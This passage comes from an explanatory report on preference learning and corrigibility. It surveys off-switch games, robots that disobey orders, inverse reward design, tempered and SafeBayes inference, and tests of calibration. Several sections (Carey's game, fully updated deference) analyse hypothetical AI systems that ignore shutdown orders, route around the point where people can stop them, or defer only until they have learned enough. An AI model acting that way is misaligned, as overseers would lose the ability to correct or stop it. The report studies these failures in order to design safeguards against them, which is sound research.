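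Listening to a person is also different from deferring to them. If the user's answers are wrong 2% of the time and the range is from −10 to 90, deferring is worth 39.7 and booking at once is worth 40. Listening to her answer and then deciding is also worth 40, because the assistant would book no matter what she said. The assistant therefore has no reason to avoid listening, but listening doesn't help her.

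Neth questions other assumptions too. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse on average, but his result applies to an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain it will update by Bayes' rule. A system that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to ask, because the answer could mislead it. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic system should give some probability to updating badly, and it can then rationally turn down free information. Neth sees a dilemma for safety proofs, since strong assumptions may not hold for real systems and weak ones prove little.

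These arguments show that deference isn't guaranteed, but they don't show how often real systems would refuse to defer. Neth replies that misleading answers are common and that one refusal could be irreversible. In another of Russell's examples, a system has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If it is confident enough that people would accept this, it may go ahead without asking.

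### When a robot should disobey

Perfect obedience is not ideal either. A self-driving car should let its owner take over if it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident. Milli and colleagues studied this trade-off in a model where a person repeatedly gives a robot orders. The robot treats each order as evidence about what the person wants, then takes the action it now believes is best.

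Milli and colleagues prove that if a robot's model is correct and it acts on the average of its posterior, it earns at least as much on average as a robot that follows every order. The two earn the same only if they always act alike, which happens only if the person never gives a bad order. In the long run, the first robot disobeys only orders that are not the best available. It eventually gains more from disobeying people who make more mistakes, but it takes longer to learn what they want. The paper uses β for the inverse of the quantity in this report's formulas, so a higher β there means more mistakes.

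The proof requires a correct model, so the paper also tests robots with wrong models in simulation. The simulated people had ten possible orders, which differed in ten features, and β was 2 in the paper's notation, or 0.5 here. Robots whose models lacked some of the features the person cared about disobeyed more than they should have, and sometimes did worse than if they had followed every order. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than a robot with the right model, but still eventually earned the maximum.

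An example shows why missing features have this effect. Suppose a user orders the middle of three hotels, priced at 80, 100 and 120, because it is quiet. If the robot knows only about price, it can conclude that she likes low prices or high ones, but neither would make the middle hotel the best choice, so it books one of the other two whatever it has learned. A robot that also considers noise can explain the order and follow it. Each extra feature adds possible reasons for an order, so fewer orders look like mistakes.

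Milli and colleagues suggest giving robots too many features rather than too few, along with a way to detect when some are missing. They also found that a robot that acts on the single best-fitting set of preferences behaves the same even if β, its estimate of how reliable people are, is wrong, because β doesn't change how the possible preferences rank. A robot that acts on its posterior average is more sensitive, because β determines how much weight it gives people's orders relative to its prior. Acting on the average is best in theory, but it may be the worse choice when nobody knows how reliable people are.

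### An order to stop that changes nothing

A missing feature usually causes a small loss each time. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a modelling error causes a large loss that the person cannot prevent. There are two equally likely types of person. A risky action is worth 2 to the first type and −50 to the second, while a safe action is worth 1 to both. The system knows all this but has to learn the person's type from their orders. In 10% of systems, however, a programmer's sign error leads the system to calculate that the risky action is worth 54 to the second type.

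A faulty system takes the risky action whatever the person orders, because it estimates that action's value at either 2 or 54 and the safe action's at only 1. In 5% of games, a faulty system is paired with the second type of person and loses 50, which lowers the average over all games by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95% can add at most 1.9, and the average is negative however well the person chooses their orders.

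Carey then lets the person order a shutdown, worth 0, after the system has chosen the risky action but before any harm occurs. A faulty system ignores the order. It treats orders as evidence about the person's type, but it calculates that continuing is better than stopping for both types, so learning the type would not make it stop. It can only explain the order as one given at random, which has a less than 1% chance of happening.

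Programmers can instead hard-code the system to stop when told to. The person can then order the safe action first and a shutdown second. A correct system obeys the first order, which gives a value of 1, while a faulty one chooses the risky action and then has to stop, which gives 0. The average value is 0.9.

That lasts only while a faulty system has to pass through the point where the person can stop it. If another route to the risky outcome avoids that point, the system takes it, and the average becomes negative again. Giving the system a large reward for shutting down doesn't help, because correct systems would then shut down too and produce nothing. Another proposal, utility indifference, makes the reward for shutting down equal to what the system expects from continuing. In Carey's version, trivial differences then determine which route the system takes. If the detour is slightly worse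 for the system, it accepts the shutdown, but if it could gain slightly by using the shutdown button's hardware for something else, it avoids the shutdown.

Carey chose the 10% and the loss of 50 to make the game unprofitable, so these figures are not evidence of how common such errors are. But a system can get a preference backwards without a programming error, as the learner in the habit example did. Carey also notes that a wrong prior would cause the same failure.

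In another of Carey's examples, a system treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The person always orders the good one. The system predicts every order correctly, so it would pass the check that Milli and colleagues propose, but it always carries out the bad one. If the good action were shutting down, the system would never shut down. Carey therefore recommends a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the prior, the reward function or the list of actions is wrong.

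A person may be unable to correct a robot even if its code is sound and its list of goals includes the right one. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example with toy blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person places the third, and the robot places the last. There are two possible shapes. One needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top.

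If the person wants both blocks at the side, the only correct move is to place one there. But someone who wanted the other shape would do the same half the time, so this move only doubles the odds of the shape the person wants. If the robot starts more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, it will still think that shape is more likely and put the last block on top. If the person placed a block on top instead, that would confirm the robot's mistake, so neither move gets the person the shape they want. Having the robot model the person as more rational doesn't help.

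Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the robot should interpret each move as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted a block on top could have made that clear by putting one there, so the robot infers from a block at the side that they want both at the side. They prove that this lets the person correct the robot, whatever its initial belief, in games where the person loses nothing by signalling. However, this robot also depends on its model of people. If someone wants one block on top but places theirs at the side without thinking about signals, the robot will build the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this robot still gives people more control, because it responds more strongly to what they do.

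### Fully updated deference

A system could also be uncertain now but expect to learn enough that it will no longer need to defer. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out this objection, which comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It describes an AI that considers three utility functions equally likely to be the right one. No single outcome is good under all three, and the AI believes that people act in ways that suit the right one. The AI starts to pursue the first, sees its programmers reach for the shutdown button and concludes that the first is wrong.

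Suppose outcomes are scored out of 100. A compromise between the two remaining utility functions would score 40, whichever is right. Picking one would score 95 if it is right and 5 if it is wrong, or 50 on average. People, who are less capable but know the right one, would score 60 after shutting the AI down. The AI therefore prefers to shut down, even though it is better than people at achieving any goal it knows.

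But the AI may be able to avoid the shutdown, study people until it knows which utility function is right, and then score 95. It prefers this to a shutdown even while still uncertain. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the original analysis of the off-switch game recognized this problem. If an agent can get the same information elsewhere, it may prefer to disable the switch, learn and only then decide.

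*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes a milder version. A robot has 100 rounds in which to propose either of two actions, and the person orders it to shut down after the first proposal. The robot infers that the first action is harmful, but the second might still be useful in the remaining 99 rounds, so it stays on and waits to propose the second. The problem goes away if the person can also answer "wait", because an order to shut down then means that neither action is worth taking. According to the essay, this is a relatively safe way to fail, since the robot does nothing in the meantime.

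Arbital argues that it is self-defeating to try to stop an AI from planning to learn by making it believe that it can't find out which utility function is right. The AI deferred only because it believed that people's actions would suit the right utility function, and if they do, it can learn from watching them. If it really can't learn any more, it will maximize the average of the remaining possible utility functions, just as it would maximize any fixed goal.

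A wide posterior gives a system a reason to defer only if the system expects the person's answer to narrow it. In the case of the driver who takes the main road home, the driver in a hurry and the reversed driver would both agree if the learner proposed the main road, so the learner would gain nothing by asking.

The full argument needs two further premises. The first is that any prior that designers know how to write down today would settle on a goal far from what people value, even after all the evidence is in. The second is that a sufficiently capable AI can foresee where its beliefs will settle and will act on those beliefs from the start. If both are true, uncertainty makes the AI no more willing to accept correction than if it had been given that wrong goal at the beginning.

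Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the first of these premises with an AI that tries to satisfy human preferences and plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain only about the colour, so it has a reason to ask people about that but not about whether they want paperclips.

Ivan Vendrov replies that this argument combines two separate problems. In Arbital's example, the AI assigns zero probability to what people really value. Any advocate of assistance games would agree that the prior must include it, so Vendrov assumes that one of the three utility functions is correct. The AI then refuses to shut down because it believes shutting down would be worse for people. Vendrov argues that the refusal does harm only if that belief is wrong, which would be an error of fact, and more capable systems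 should make fewer of those. He accepts that competition may favour systems that act powerfully over systems with accurate beliefs, but considers this a different objection.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replies that Vendrov's assumption removes the difficulty that corrigibility was supposed to solve. Many researchers, citing Steinhardt and Evans on misspecification, doubt that anyone can write down a learning procedure that reaches the right answer even with unlimited data. They want corrigibility as a safeguard in case the procedure is wrong. The problem of fully updated deference shows that uncertainty about utility isn't such a safeguard, because it stops producing deference once the system has finished learning, even if the result is wrong.

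Christiano's answer seems stronger, because a prior that includes the right utility function is not enough. The learner in the habit example gave the right preference some probability and still became almost certain of the wrong one, and more intelligence would not necessarily have revealed the mistake. Vendrov's reply therefore holds only if the model linking preferences to behaviour is also right, or at least improves as the system learns.

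Christiano acknowledges two reasons for optimism about uncertainty. A system may still have things to learn for a long time, so it could keep deferring through an important period. He also reports Russell's view that cognitive science may keep pace with AI, so designers would always have a good enough prior for the systems they build. Uncertainty would then be useful as a temporary measure, even if Yudkowsky's argument is correct about the limit.

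### Deference that doesn't depend on uncertainty

Some researchers have tried to secure deference without relying on what a system believes about people. Elliott Thornley proposes giving an agent incomplete preferences, so that it has no preference between a longer and a shorter run before shutdown but does not consider them equally good. For example, it might prefer earning 8 to earning 7 over ten days, but have no preference between either and a twenty-day plan. It then has no reason to spend resources resisting shutdown to get a longer run. *The Veto Variable* points out that this approach does not require uncertainty about the objective.

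*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises two objections to Thornley's 2025 version, which compares only histories of the same length. The restriction can reduce performance, and the agent treats a tiny chance of continuing to run after a shutdown order as certain. The paper instead converts a given goal into one that allows updates. It claims that an agent with the new goal shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its original goal. An extension covers agents that the first one creates.

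In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi separates a system's task from its duty to defer. The system has five utility functions, rewarding deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and success at the task. The task reward is bounded, and the functions' weights are far enough apart that no gain on a lower priority can make up for a loss on a higher one. Under this scheme, the sign error in Carey's game could still make a system choose the wrong task, but the extra 54 points it expected could not outweigh an order to stop. Nayebi claims proofs for a single-round off-switch game in which the players don't see everything, and for games with several steps. The proofs cover a system with the five functions as specified, which engineers still have to build.

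*The Veto Variable* also describes Christiano's suggestion to rely on training rather than a formal guarantee. If developers reward deference and penalize attempts to avoid shutdown, a system may learn to stay corrigible. The system wouldn't need to doubt its objective, but the training would have to carry over to situations it didn't cover.

A system that always stops on command may still fail to ask before it acts. The hotel assistant with the narrow belief could have a perfect off switch and still book the room, because its user wouldn't know there was anything to stop. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) addresses this by training a system to decide when to ask. It leaves an existing AI agent unchanged and adds a layer that chooses at each step between acting and asking, while a human overseer chooses between trusting and checking. The overseer can change the action or shut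 the agent down only if the agent asks and the overseer checks.

Overman and Bayati prove that if the agent gains by acting more independently, the human cannot lose by it, provided that asking carries a penalty for the agent and both sides' incentives follow a single shared measure. The designer has to set the rewards so that these conditions hold. In a grid world where lava appeared after the original agent's training, the agent learned to ask when it came close to the lava, and the overseer learned to check at the same points. The agent reached its goal without entering the lava, even though the overseer didn't know the goal and only picked random moves that avoided immediate danger.

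They also tested the method on tasks in which an AI uses software tools to follow vague instructions and might, for instance, give the wrong guests access to a smart lock. The agent and the overseer were each a language model with 30 billion parameters, and training reduced safety violations. The agent learned when to ask by being penalized for violations, and didn't need a probability distribution over anyone's preferences. If the designer's definition of a violation leaves out something people care about, the agent gets no penalty for going ahead without asking.

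## Learners that notice or allow for a wrong model

To ask for help at the right moments, a system needs some sign that its model of people may be wrong. Some researchers have therefore designed learners that can detect when none of their hypotheses fits the data. Others limit how much a learner concludes from its data, or how boldly it acts on those conclusions.

### When nothing explains what a person did

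Most learners that use the Boltzmann rule fix β, the measure of how reliably people choose well, in advance. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, treat β as a second unknown and infer it together with the reward. If a person's movement is close to ideal under one of the reward functions a robot knows, the robot infers that reward function and a high β. If the movement looks poor under all of them, the most probable β is low whichever one the robot considers, which suggests that the right one is missing. The robot raises a flag if, for every candidate reward function θ,

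most probable β given θ < ε

where the designer chooses the threshold ε.

A low β also limits what the robot learns. At β = 0 the Boltzmann rule predicts random behaviour whatever the reward, so the movement is not evidence for any candidate over another and the robot's beliefs don't change. The researchers fixed the overall size of the rewards to make β comparable between candidates, because doubling every reward and halving β would leave the predictions unchanged.

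The researchers tested the method with 12 people who guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot considered only three things that a person might care about: moving efficiently, keeping the cup close to the table and keeping it away from a laptop. The researchers knew the true preferences because they had told people what to prioritize.

When people protected the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right reward with a high β. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, a preference the robot had no way to represent, β was low for every candidate. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered β further.

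The method failed when people gave the same demonstration from a different starting position. Some of their movements happened to avoid the laptop as well, and the robot confidently inferred from one of these that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Other people took a shorter path close to the laptop, which kept the robot's confidence fairly low after all the demonstrations. If all 12 people had gone around the laptop, more demonstrations would only have made the robot more confident in its mistake.

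The robot could also have low confidence when its candidates included the right reward. It scored closeness to the table by adding up the cup's distance from the table at every moment, so the ideal movement was to drop straight down and then slide across. People lowered the cup gradually instead, so a single demonstration gave no clear answer, although all 12 together did. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing reward function from a wrong model of how people act. The designer can therefore tell from low confidence that something is wrong, but not what to fix.

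A second version of the method works while the robot is moving and a person pushes it to correct it. It estimates β by comparing the push with the weakest push that would have had the same effect on the things the robot knows about:

β = k / (2λ × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the actual push, u* is the weakest push that would have had the same effect, k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ is how much people are assumed to dislike effort. Suppose k is 7, λ is 1, and a push with a squared size of 4 would have been enough. A push with a squared size of 5 then gives a β of 3.5, and one with a squared size of 25 gives 0.17. In the second case, the person was probably trying to change something else. The less likely it is that the robot's known features explain a push, the less the robot learns from it.

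In a study with 12 participants, some pushed the robot to correct a feature missing from its model, such as the angle of the cup. A robot with a fixed β misread these pushes as corrections to the distance to the table, and people had to undo the result. The robot that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the desired movement. When the model included the relevant feature, the researchers found no significant difference between the two robots. Estimating β prevented false learning, but the robot still didn't learn to hold the cup upright.

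A warning triggered by a low inferred β would give little protection against the habit in the earlier two-option example, where a person prefers B but often picks A. If the options differ in value by 1, a person who picks A 60% of the time appears to prefer A with a β of 0.41, and a threshold of 0.5 would trigger the warning. But if the person picked A 95% of the time, the inferred β would be 2.9 and there would be no warning, because a stronger habit looks like a more reliable preference.

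### Checking whether an order makes sense

Milli and colleagues propose a test for robots that take orders and act on the single best-fitting set of preferences. After one order, such a robot will obey if any preferences it can represent would make the ordered action the best one. If it would disobey a first order, either the person made an unusual mistake or the robot's model is missing a feature that the person cares about.

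The robot obeys its first B orders regardless. For each one, it works out what it would have done had that been the first order it ever received. It then calculates

agreement = orders it would have followed / B

If the agreement is above 1 − ε, the robot starts acting on its own estimate of the person's preferences. Otherwise it keeps obeying. For example, the robot that knows only the prices of three hotels has a user who sometimes orders the middle one because it is quiet. If she does this in four of ten bookings, the agreement is 60%, and the robot should leave the choice of hotel to her.

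This is an example of what Milli and colleagues call policy mixing, in which a robot sometimes obeys outright and otherwise acts on its own estimate. As long as the share of orders it obeys outright falls to zero, a robot with a correct model loses nothing in the long run. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, the test improved the results of robots that were missing features and didn't worsen the results of the others.

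The test becomes weaker as the robot's model includes more features. If ten options differ in nine or more unrelated features, each option is the best under some set of preferences. The simulations had ten options and ten features, so a robot that lacked only one feature would have passed no matter how much the person cared about that feature. Bobu and colleagues recognize the same difficulty with their own method. When a learner has many hypotheses, one of them can usually explain any single action, so the learner needs many varied actions before every hypothesis fails. A robot could instead check whether one set of preferences explains all ten orders together, but then it would have to decide how many mismatches to attribute to human error.

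The test also assumes that the robot understands the orders. In Carey's counterexample, a system that confuses a good action with a bad one passes the test and then does the bad one. A booking assistant might do this if its database merged two hotels with the same name in different cities. It would predict its user's orders perfectly and send her to the wrong city. She would quickly notice the error, but the test wouldn't detect it because it only compares the assistant's predictions with her orders. Carey argues more broadly that a system that checks for some modelling errors remains exposed to the others.

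### Learning more slowly

A learner that can't tell whether its model is wrong could still give less weight to the data. In a tempered posterior, the designer raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R)^η × P(R)

At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the learner never updates its beliefs. With η = 0.1, the million-to-one odds from 50 trials in the two-option example shrink to 4 to 1. They still favour the wrong option, and after 500 trials with the same habit they reach a million to one again, so a fixed η only delays the false certainty.

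Tempering works better when the learner is right about the direction but wrong about the amount of noise. In the earlier meal-rating example, the learner's interval was a third as wide as it should have been, so setting η to 1/9 corrects it exactly by tripling its width.

In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014), Grünwald and van Ommen studied a less obvious failure of this kind. In their simulations, a learner predicted an outcome from up to 50 inputs, of which only four mattered. It assumed that every observation was equally noisy, but half had no noise at all, because every input and the outcome were exactly zero, and the rest had twice the average variance. A preference learner would make a similar mistake if it assumed that people's choices were equally noisy on every question, when half the questions were so easy that nobody got them wrong.

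Although the correct answer fits these easy observations perfectly, they led ordinary Bayesian learning to favour needlessly complicated models, predict badly and underestimate its own errors. It needed much more data to recover with 100 possible inputs than with 50. The extra inputs did no harm when the assumption about noise was correct.

Bayesian inference favored complicated models because their predictions agree where every input is zero and disagree elsewhere. Averaging them therefore gives a forecast with low uncertainty for the easy observations and high uncertainty for the others, similar to the uneven noise. The average forecasts well by the usual Bayesian score even though the individual models are poor.

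Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy, SafeBayes, chooses η by a different score. For each of a range of η values, it goes through the data in order, calculates the tempered posterior from the earlier observations, and measures how badly a hypothesis drawn at random from that posterior would predict the next observation. It picks the η with the lowest total penalty. A collection of poor hypotheses can't score well by averaging out its members' errors. In one of the paper's examples, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4. It did far better than ordinary Bayesian learning when the model was wrong and only slightly worse when it was right. Grünwald and van Ommen call their wrong-model test "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data cause the same trouble.

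SafeBayes would not correct the learner in the habit example. Under the 80% assumption, the average penalty per trial is 0.78 for the hypothesis "prefers A" and 1.05 for "prefers B". Setting η to 1 makes the learner certain of "prefers A" soonest, so it gives the lowest total penalty on average. SafeBayes is meant to lead a learner to the hypothesis closest to the data, which here is "prefers A", even though the person prefers B.

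### Adding the missing explanation

The learner could avoid this mistake if its hypotheses included the habit. Suppose it now considers four kinds of person, two who choose without any habit and two whose habit works against their preference:

| Kind of person | Prior probability | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | 40% | 60% |
| Prefers B but is drawn to A | 10% | 60% |
| Prefers B | 40% | 40% |
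| Prefers A but is drawn to B | 10% | 40% |

After 30 choices of A in 50 trials, the learner is nearly sure that the person is one of the first two kinds. Those two predict the same choices, so the odds between them stay at 4 to 1. The learner is 79% sure that the person prefers A. After 300 choices of A in 500 trials, it is 80% sure, and more choices of this kind will not raise that figure.

80% is the calibrated answer because, among 1,000 people who pick A 60% of the time, from a population that matches the prior, about 800 prefer A, and about 200 prefer B and have the habit. The wider learner assigns each of them an 80% probability of preferring A, which matches the actual share. The narrower learner becomes almost certain that each of them prefers A and is wrong about roughly 200.

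Both learners would still choose A if they had to act at once. The wider learner does better only if it can respond to its uncertainty, for example by asking. If giving someone the wrong option counts as a loss of 1, choosing A with 80% confidence loses 0.2 on average, so a reliable answer can prevent an average loss of up to 0.2 each time. However, the 800 people without the habit can never convince the wider learner by their choices alone, so it may keep bothering them with questions about a preference they have shown hundreds of times.

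The 10% also has to come from a source other than the choices. If the designer gave the habits as much prior probability as the plain preferences, the learner would stay at 50% and learn nothing about what anyone wants. A designer who keeps adding explanations without judging how common they are gets the unlimited ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

Adding hypotheses doesn't always help, even when there is enough computing power to handle them. Milli and colleagues found that robots with extra, irrelevant features still learned to act well, because their larger set of hypotheses contained the truth. In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments, extra inputs made things worse. The learner already had the right inputs but wrongly assumed that the noise was constant, and the extra inputs gave it more ways to compensate for that error. It needed a hypothesis in which the noise varied.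 Widening a learner's hypotheses is therefore safest when the designer has some idea of what is missing.

### Reading a stated goal as evidence

Designers can also make mistakes when they write a reward function by hand. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never considers lava, so her reward function doesn't penalize it. A robot that follows her reward function literally will drive into lava if it's in the way.

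Inverse reward design has the robot treat the reward function as evidence about what Alice wants. The robot assumes that she chose it because it produces good behaviour in the environment she had in mind:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is how well the resulting behaviour would score on the true reward in that environment, and β is how good the robot assumes Alice is at designing rewards. Computing this exactly takes a great deal of computation. As an approximation, the robot can work out how it would behave in Alice's environment under the stated reward, then treat that behaviour as if she had demonstrated it β times.

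Alice's environment contained no lava. A true reward that penalizes lava and one that ignores it would lead to the same behaviour there, so her choice leaves the odds between them at the prior. Here, the robot can use the ambiguity that kept the wider learner at 80% to identify which parts of its instructions to distrust.

The same reasoning covers instructions that nobody noticed were ambiguous. In one example, two sensors always classified the same squares as targets during training. In a new environment, one sensor classifies some squares as targets and the other classifies them as grass. A robot that takes Alice's reward function literally goes to these squares, because the function happened to use the sensor that classifies them as targets. The inverse reward design robot goes to a target that both sensors detect.

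A robot that is unsure about lava can still drive into it. If the robot assigns equal probability to lava being worth 5 or −5, the average value is 0, and a robot that plans for the average will drive straight through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine inverse reward design with planning that avoids risk. They report that the combination did much better than literal obedience, including when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no ready-made feature for lava.

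The method still assumes that the true reward is among the robot's candidates and that the robot knows which environment Alice had in mind. If she had made the robot heatproof and left out a lava penalty on purpose, but the robot had no record of this, it would take needless detours around lava.

### Acting on the worst case

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to plan cautiously. The simplest is to judge each plan by its worst result under any reward function the robot considers possible. For language models, the same rule means using the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models.

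Imagine that a robot has to deliver a parcel. The quickest route crosses unfamiliar red ground, and a longer one crosses grass.

| Plan | Nothing on the way matters | Red ground is harmful | Grass is newly sown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the red ground | 10 | −50 | 10 |
| Go around over the grass | 7 | 7 | −20 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot considers only the first column, it crosses the red ground. If it allows for the red ground being harmful, the worst result of crossing is −50, so it goes around and earns at least 7. If it also allows for someone having sown the grass, the worst result of going around is −20, so it stays put. Each further possible harm it considers rules out more plans, until only doing nothing is left.

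But doing nothing isn't always the safest plan. Suppose the robot adds the possibility that the parcel contains urgent medicine, and that staying put would then score −60. The worst results become −50, −20 and −60, so it now drives over the grass. Its choice has changed three times only because it considered more possibilities, without any new evidence about the route.

Worst-case choice also ignores how likely each possibility is. In the first two columns, a robot that plans for the average crosses the red ground if the chance of harm is below 5% and goes around if it is higher. A worst-case robot goes around even if the chance is one in a billion. Designers can avoid this by considering only reward functions above some minimum probability, but then the robot's caution depends on the learner's confidence. The narrow learner in the habit example gives "prefers B" a probability of about one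 in a million after 50 trials. With a minimum of one in a thousand, it would drop that possibility and give the person A.

Adding 100 to every entry in the second column doesn't change which plan is best if the red ground is harmful, but it can change what the robot does. If the robot considers only the first two columns, the worst result of crossing becomes 10 and the worst result of going around stays at 7, so the robot crosses. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* mentions comparing each reward with that of a fixed reference point, which removes this problem. The reference point in the table is staying put, so that plan's first three values are all 0.

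The robot can also take the worst case for each place it passes through or for the route as a whole. Suppose a route crosses both sand and gravel, and one of them is worth 5 and the other −5, but the robot doesn't know which. The whole route is worth 0 either way. If the robot takes the worst case for each surface separately, it scores the route at −10, because it assumes both surfaces are bad, even though only one is bad under either possible reward function.

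### People with more than one scale of value

Worst-case choice uses a set of reward functions because the learner doesn't know which one is right. A set could also describe a person who judges options by several standards and has no fixed way to combine them. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) build a learner on this idea in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*.

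They point out that when a person wavers between options they can't compare, a learner that ranks options on a single scale will mistake the wavering for error. Their learner instead lets people keep more than one option, and infers several utility functions at once. In one version, a person keeps any option that is best by at least one of their utility functions.

In their simulated example, an option worth 9.47 on one utility function and 3.05 on the other beats an option worth 7.25 and 1.79, so the person keeps only the first. When the first option is compared with one worth 9.10 and 8.88, each is better on one function, so the person keeps both. From 100 such choices, the learner recovered both utility functions, apart from changes of scale that would not affect any choice.

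An assistant with this knowledge can act when one option is best on every scale and otherwise leave the decision to the person. This partly answers Spizzirri's objection that a system with several objectives must eventually weigh them against each other, because the person can do the weighing instead.

The drawback is that the assistant decides less often. If two options have unrelated values on each scale, one of them is better on every scale half the time with two scales, about 6% of the time with five, and about once in 500 comparisons with ten. The learner also needs people to be able to answer "both", which most comparison data don't allow.

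Using several scales would not help in the habit case, where the person has one clear preference and acts against it. Letting them keep both options would reveal that preference only if the question made them stop and think. Benavoli and colleagues model human error as random noise and as an inability to tell nearly equal options apart, but a habit pushes choices steadily in one direction.

### Hypotheses that leave gaps

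All of these learners work best when the truth, or something close to it, is among their hypotheses. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, assumes that it usually isn't. A learner is smaller than the world it is part of, so it can't hold a complete and accurate model of that world, and any fully detailed hypothesis it has will be wrong somewhere.

The theory therefore allows hypotheses to be incomplete. An ordinary hypothesis gives an exact probability to everything the learner might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, which can describe some parts of the world and leave the rest open. For example, the set might contain every distribution in which a machine prints a 0 on even-numbered days, whatever it does on odd-numbered days. This hypothesis can be true even if the learner could never work out what the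 machine does on odd-numbered days.

The agent judges each plan by its lowest average utility across the distributions in the set. The aim is to guarantee that if one of the agent's hypotheses is true, the agent will eventually do about as well as that hypothesis allows in the worst case. Unlike worst-case choice over reward functions, which guards against uncertainty about what is valuable, this method guards against uncertainty about how the world behaves.

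A preference learner could use the same idea to avoid committing to an exact model of people. To allow for habits, it might assume that someone who prefers A picks it between 50% and 90% of the time, and that someone who prefers B picks A between 10% and 65% of the time. The person who picks A 60% of the time fits both descriptions, so further choices at that rate would never rule out either. If the right option is worth 1, the wrong one is worth −1 and asking subtracts 0.1, the learner would ask, because giving the person either option could lead to −1, while a reliable answer guarantees 0.9.

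Unlike the wider Bayesian learner, it gets this result without guessing how common habits are. But it still has to set a limit on how strong they can be. If a person who prefers B picked A 75% of the time out of habit, the data would eventually rule out "prefers B", and the learner would again be sure of the wrong preference. Infra-Bayesianism also doesn't specify how choices relate to preferences. In its basic form, the agent already knows its utility function, so a designer using it for value learning has to supply that link, including the 65% limit.

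## Designing experiments that test confidence about hidden preferences

Every learner described so far depends on something its designer assumed about people, such as how common a habit is or how strong it can be. To find out whether a learner's confidence is justified, a researcher needs to know how often its intervals contain what people really want, and no record of behaviour shows that. The researcher can instead simulate people and choose their preferences. With real people, the researcher can change the setting in which they choose, or compare their choices with other evidence of what they want.

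### Choosing the preferences in advance

People's own reports of their reward functions are an unreliable standard for testing whether a learner can recover those functions from what the same people do. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain that an answer is also behaviour, so biases can affect it. If researchers are wrong about those biases, they will score the learner against wrong answers without knowing it.

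A perfect planner values a situation by finding the action with the highest total of immediate reward and discounted future value. Chan and colleagues simulated people by changing one part of this rule at a time. Some simulated people exaggerated the chance of good outcomes, some looked only a few steps ahead, and some felt losses more strongly than gains. Each bias had an adjustable strength. A learner that treated these people as merely noisy could do worse than one that ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. Knowing the type of bias often helped a great deal, even when the learner was wrong about how strong the bias was.

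Each learner was scored by its log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward. Lower is better, and a learner that has observed nothing scores 4.2 if there are 64 equally likely rewards. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes, but it also rewards precision, so it can hide poor calibration. Suppose one learner always narrows the 64 rewards to eight equally likely ones that include the truth, which scores 2.08. Another gives one reward a probability of 90%, spreads the other 10% evenly over the rest, and is right about its favored reward 70% of the time. It averages 2.01, which is slightly better, although its 90% sets (the smallest sets of rewards to which it gives at least 90% probability) contain the truth only 70% of the time. A researcher who wants to know whether a learner's confidence is justified therefore also has to measure coverage, which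 is how often these sets contain the truth.

### A full test of coverage

Suppose an assistant has to use 25 of a diner's ratings to estimate how much the diner values a restaurant. The researcher creates 200 simulated diners and gives each a true value drawn at random between −2 and 2, where 0 is the value of eating at home. A program generates three sets of ratings for each diner. The honest ratings scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 1. The polite ratings are the same but 0.3 higher. The erratic ratings also scatter around the true value, but with a standard deviation of 2.

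Three learners analyse every set and report a 90% interval for the diner's true value. They all start with a flat prior over that value, but they make different assumptions about the ratings. With enough diners, their coverage would settle at these figures:

| What the learner assumes | Honest diners | Polite diners | Erratic diners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest ratings, standard deviation of 1 | 90% | 56% | 59% |
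| Honest ratings, standard deviation estimated from the data | 90% | 57% | 90% |
| Standard deviation of 1, but all of a diner's ratings may be too high or too low, typically by 0.3 | 99.7% | 93% | 86% |

The second learner handles the erratic diners because it can represent them. Neither of the first two can represent politeness, and the test shows how much this hurts their calibration. The third learner handles polite diners, but its intervals are much wider than they need to be when diners are honest.

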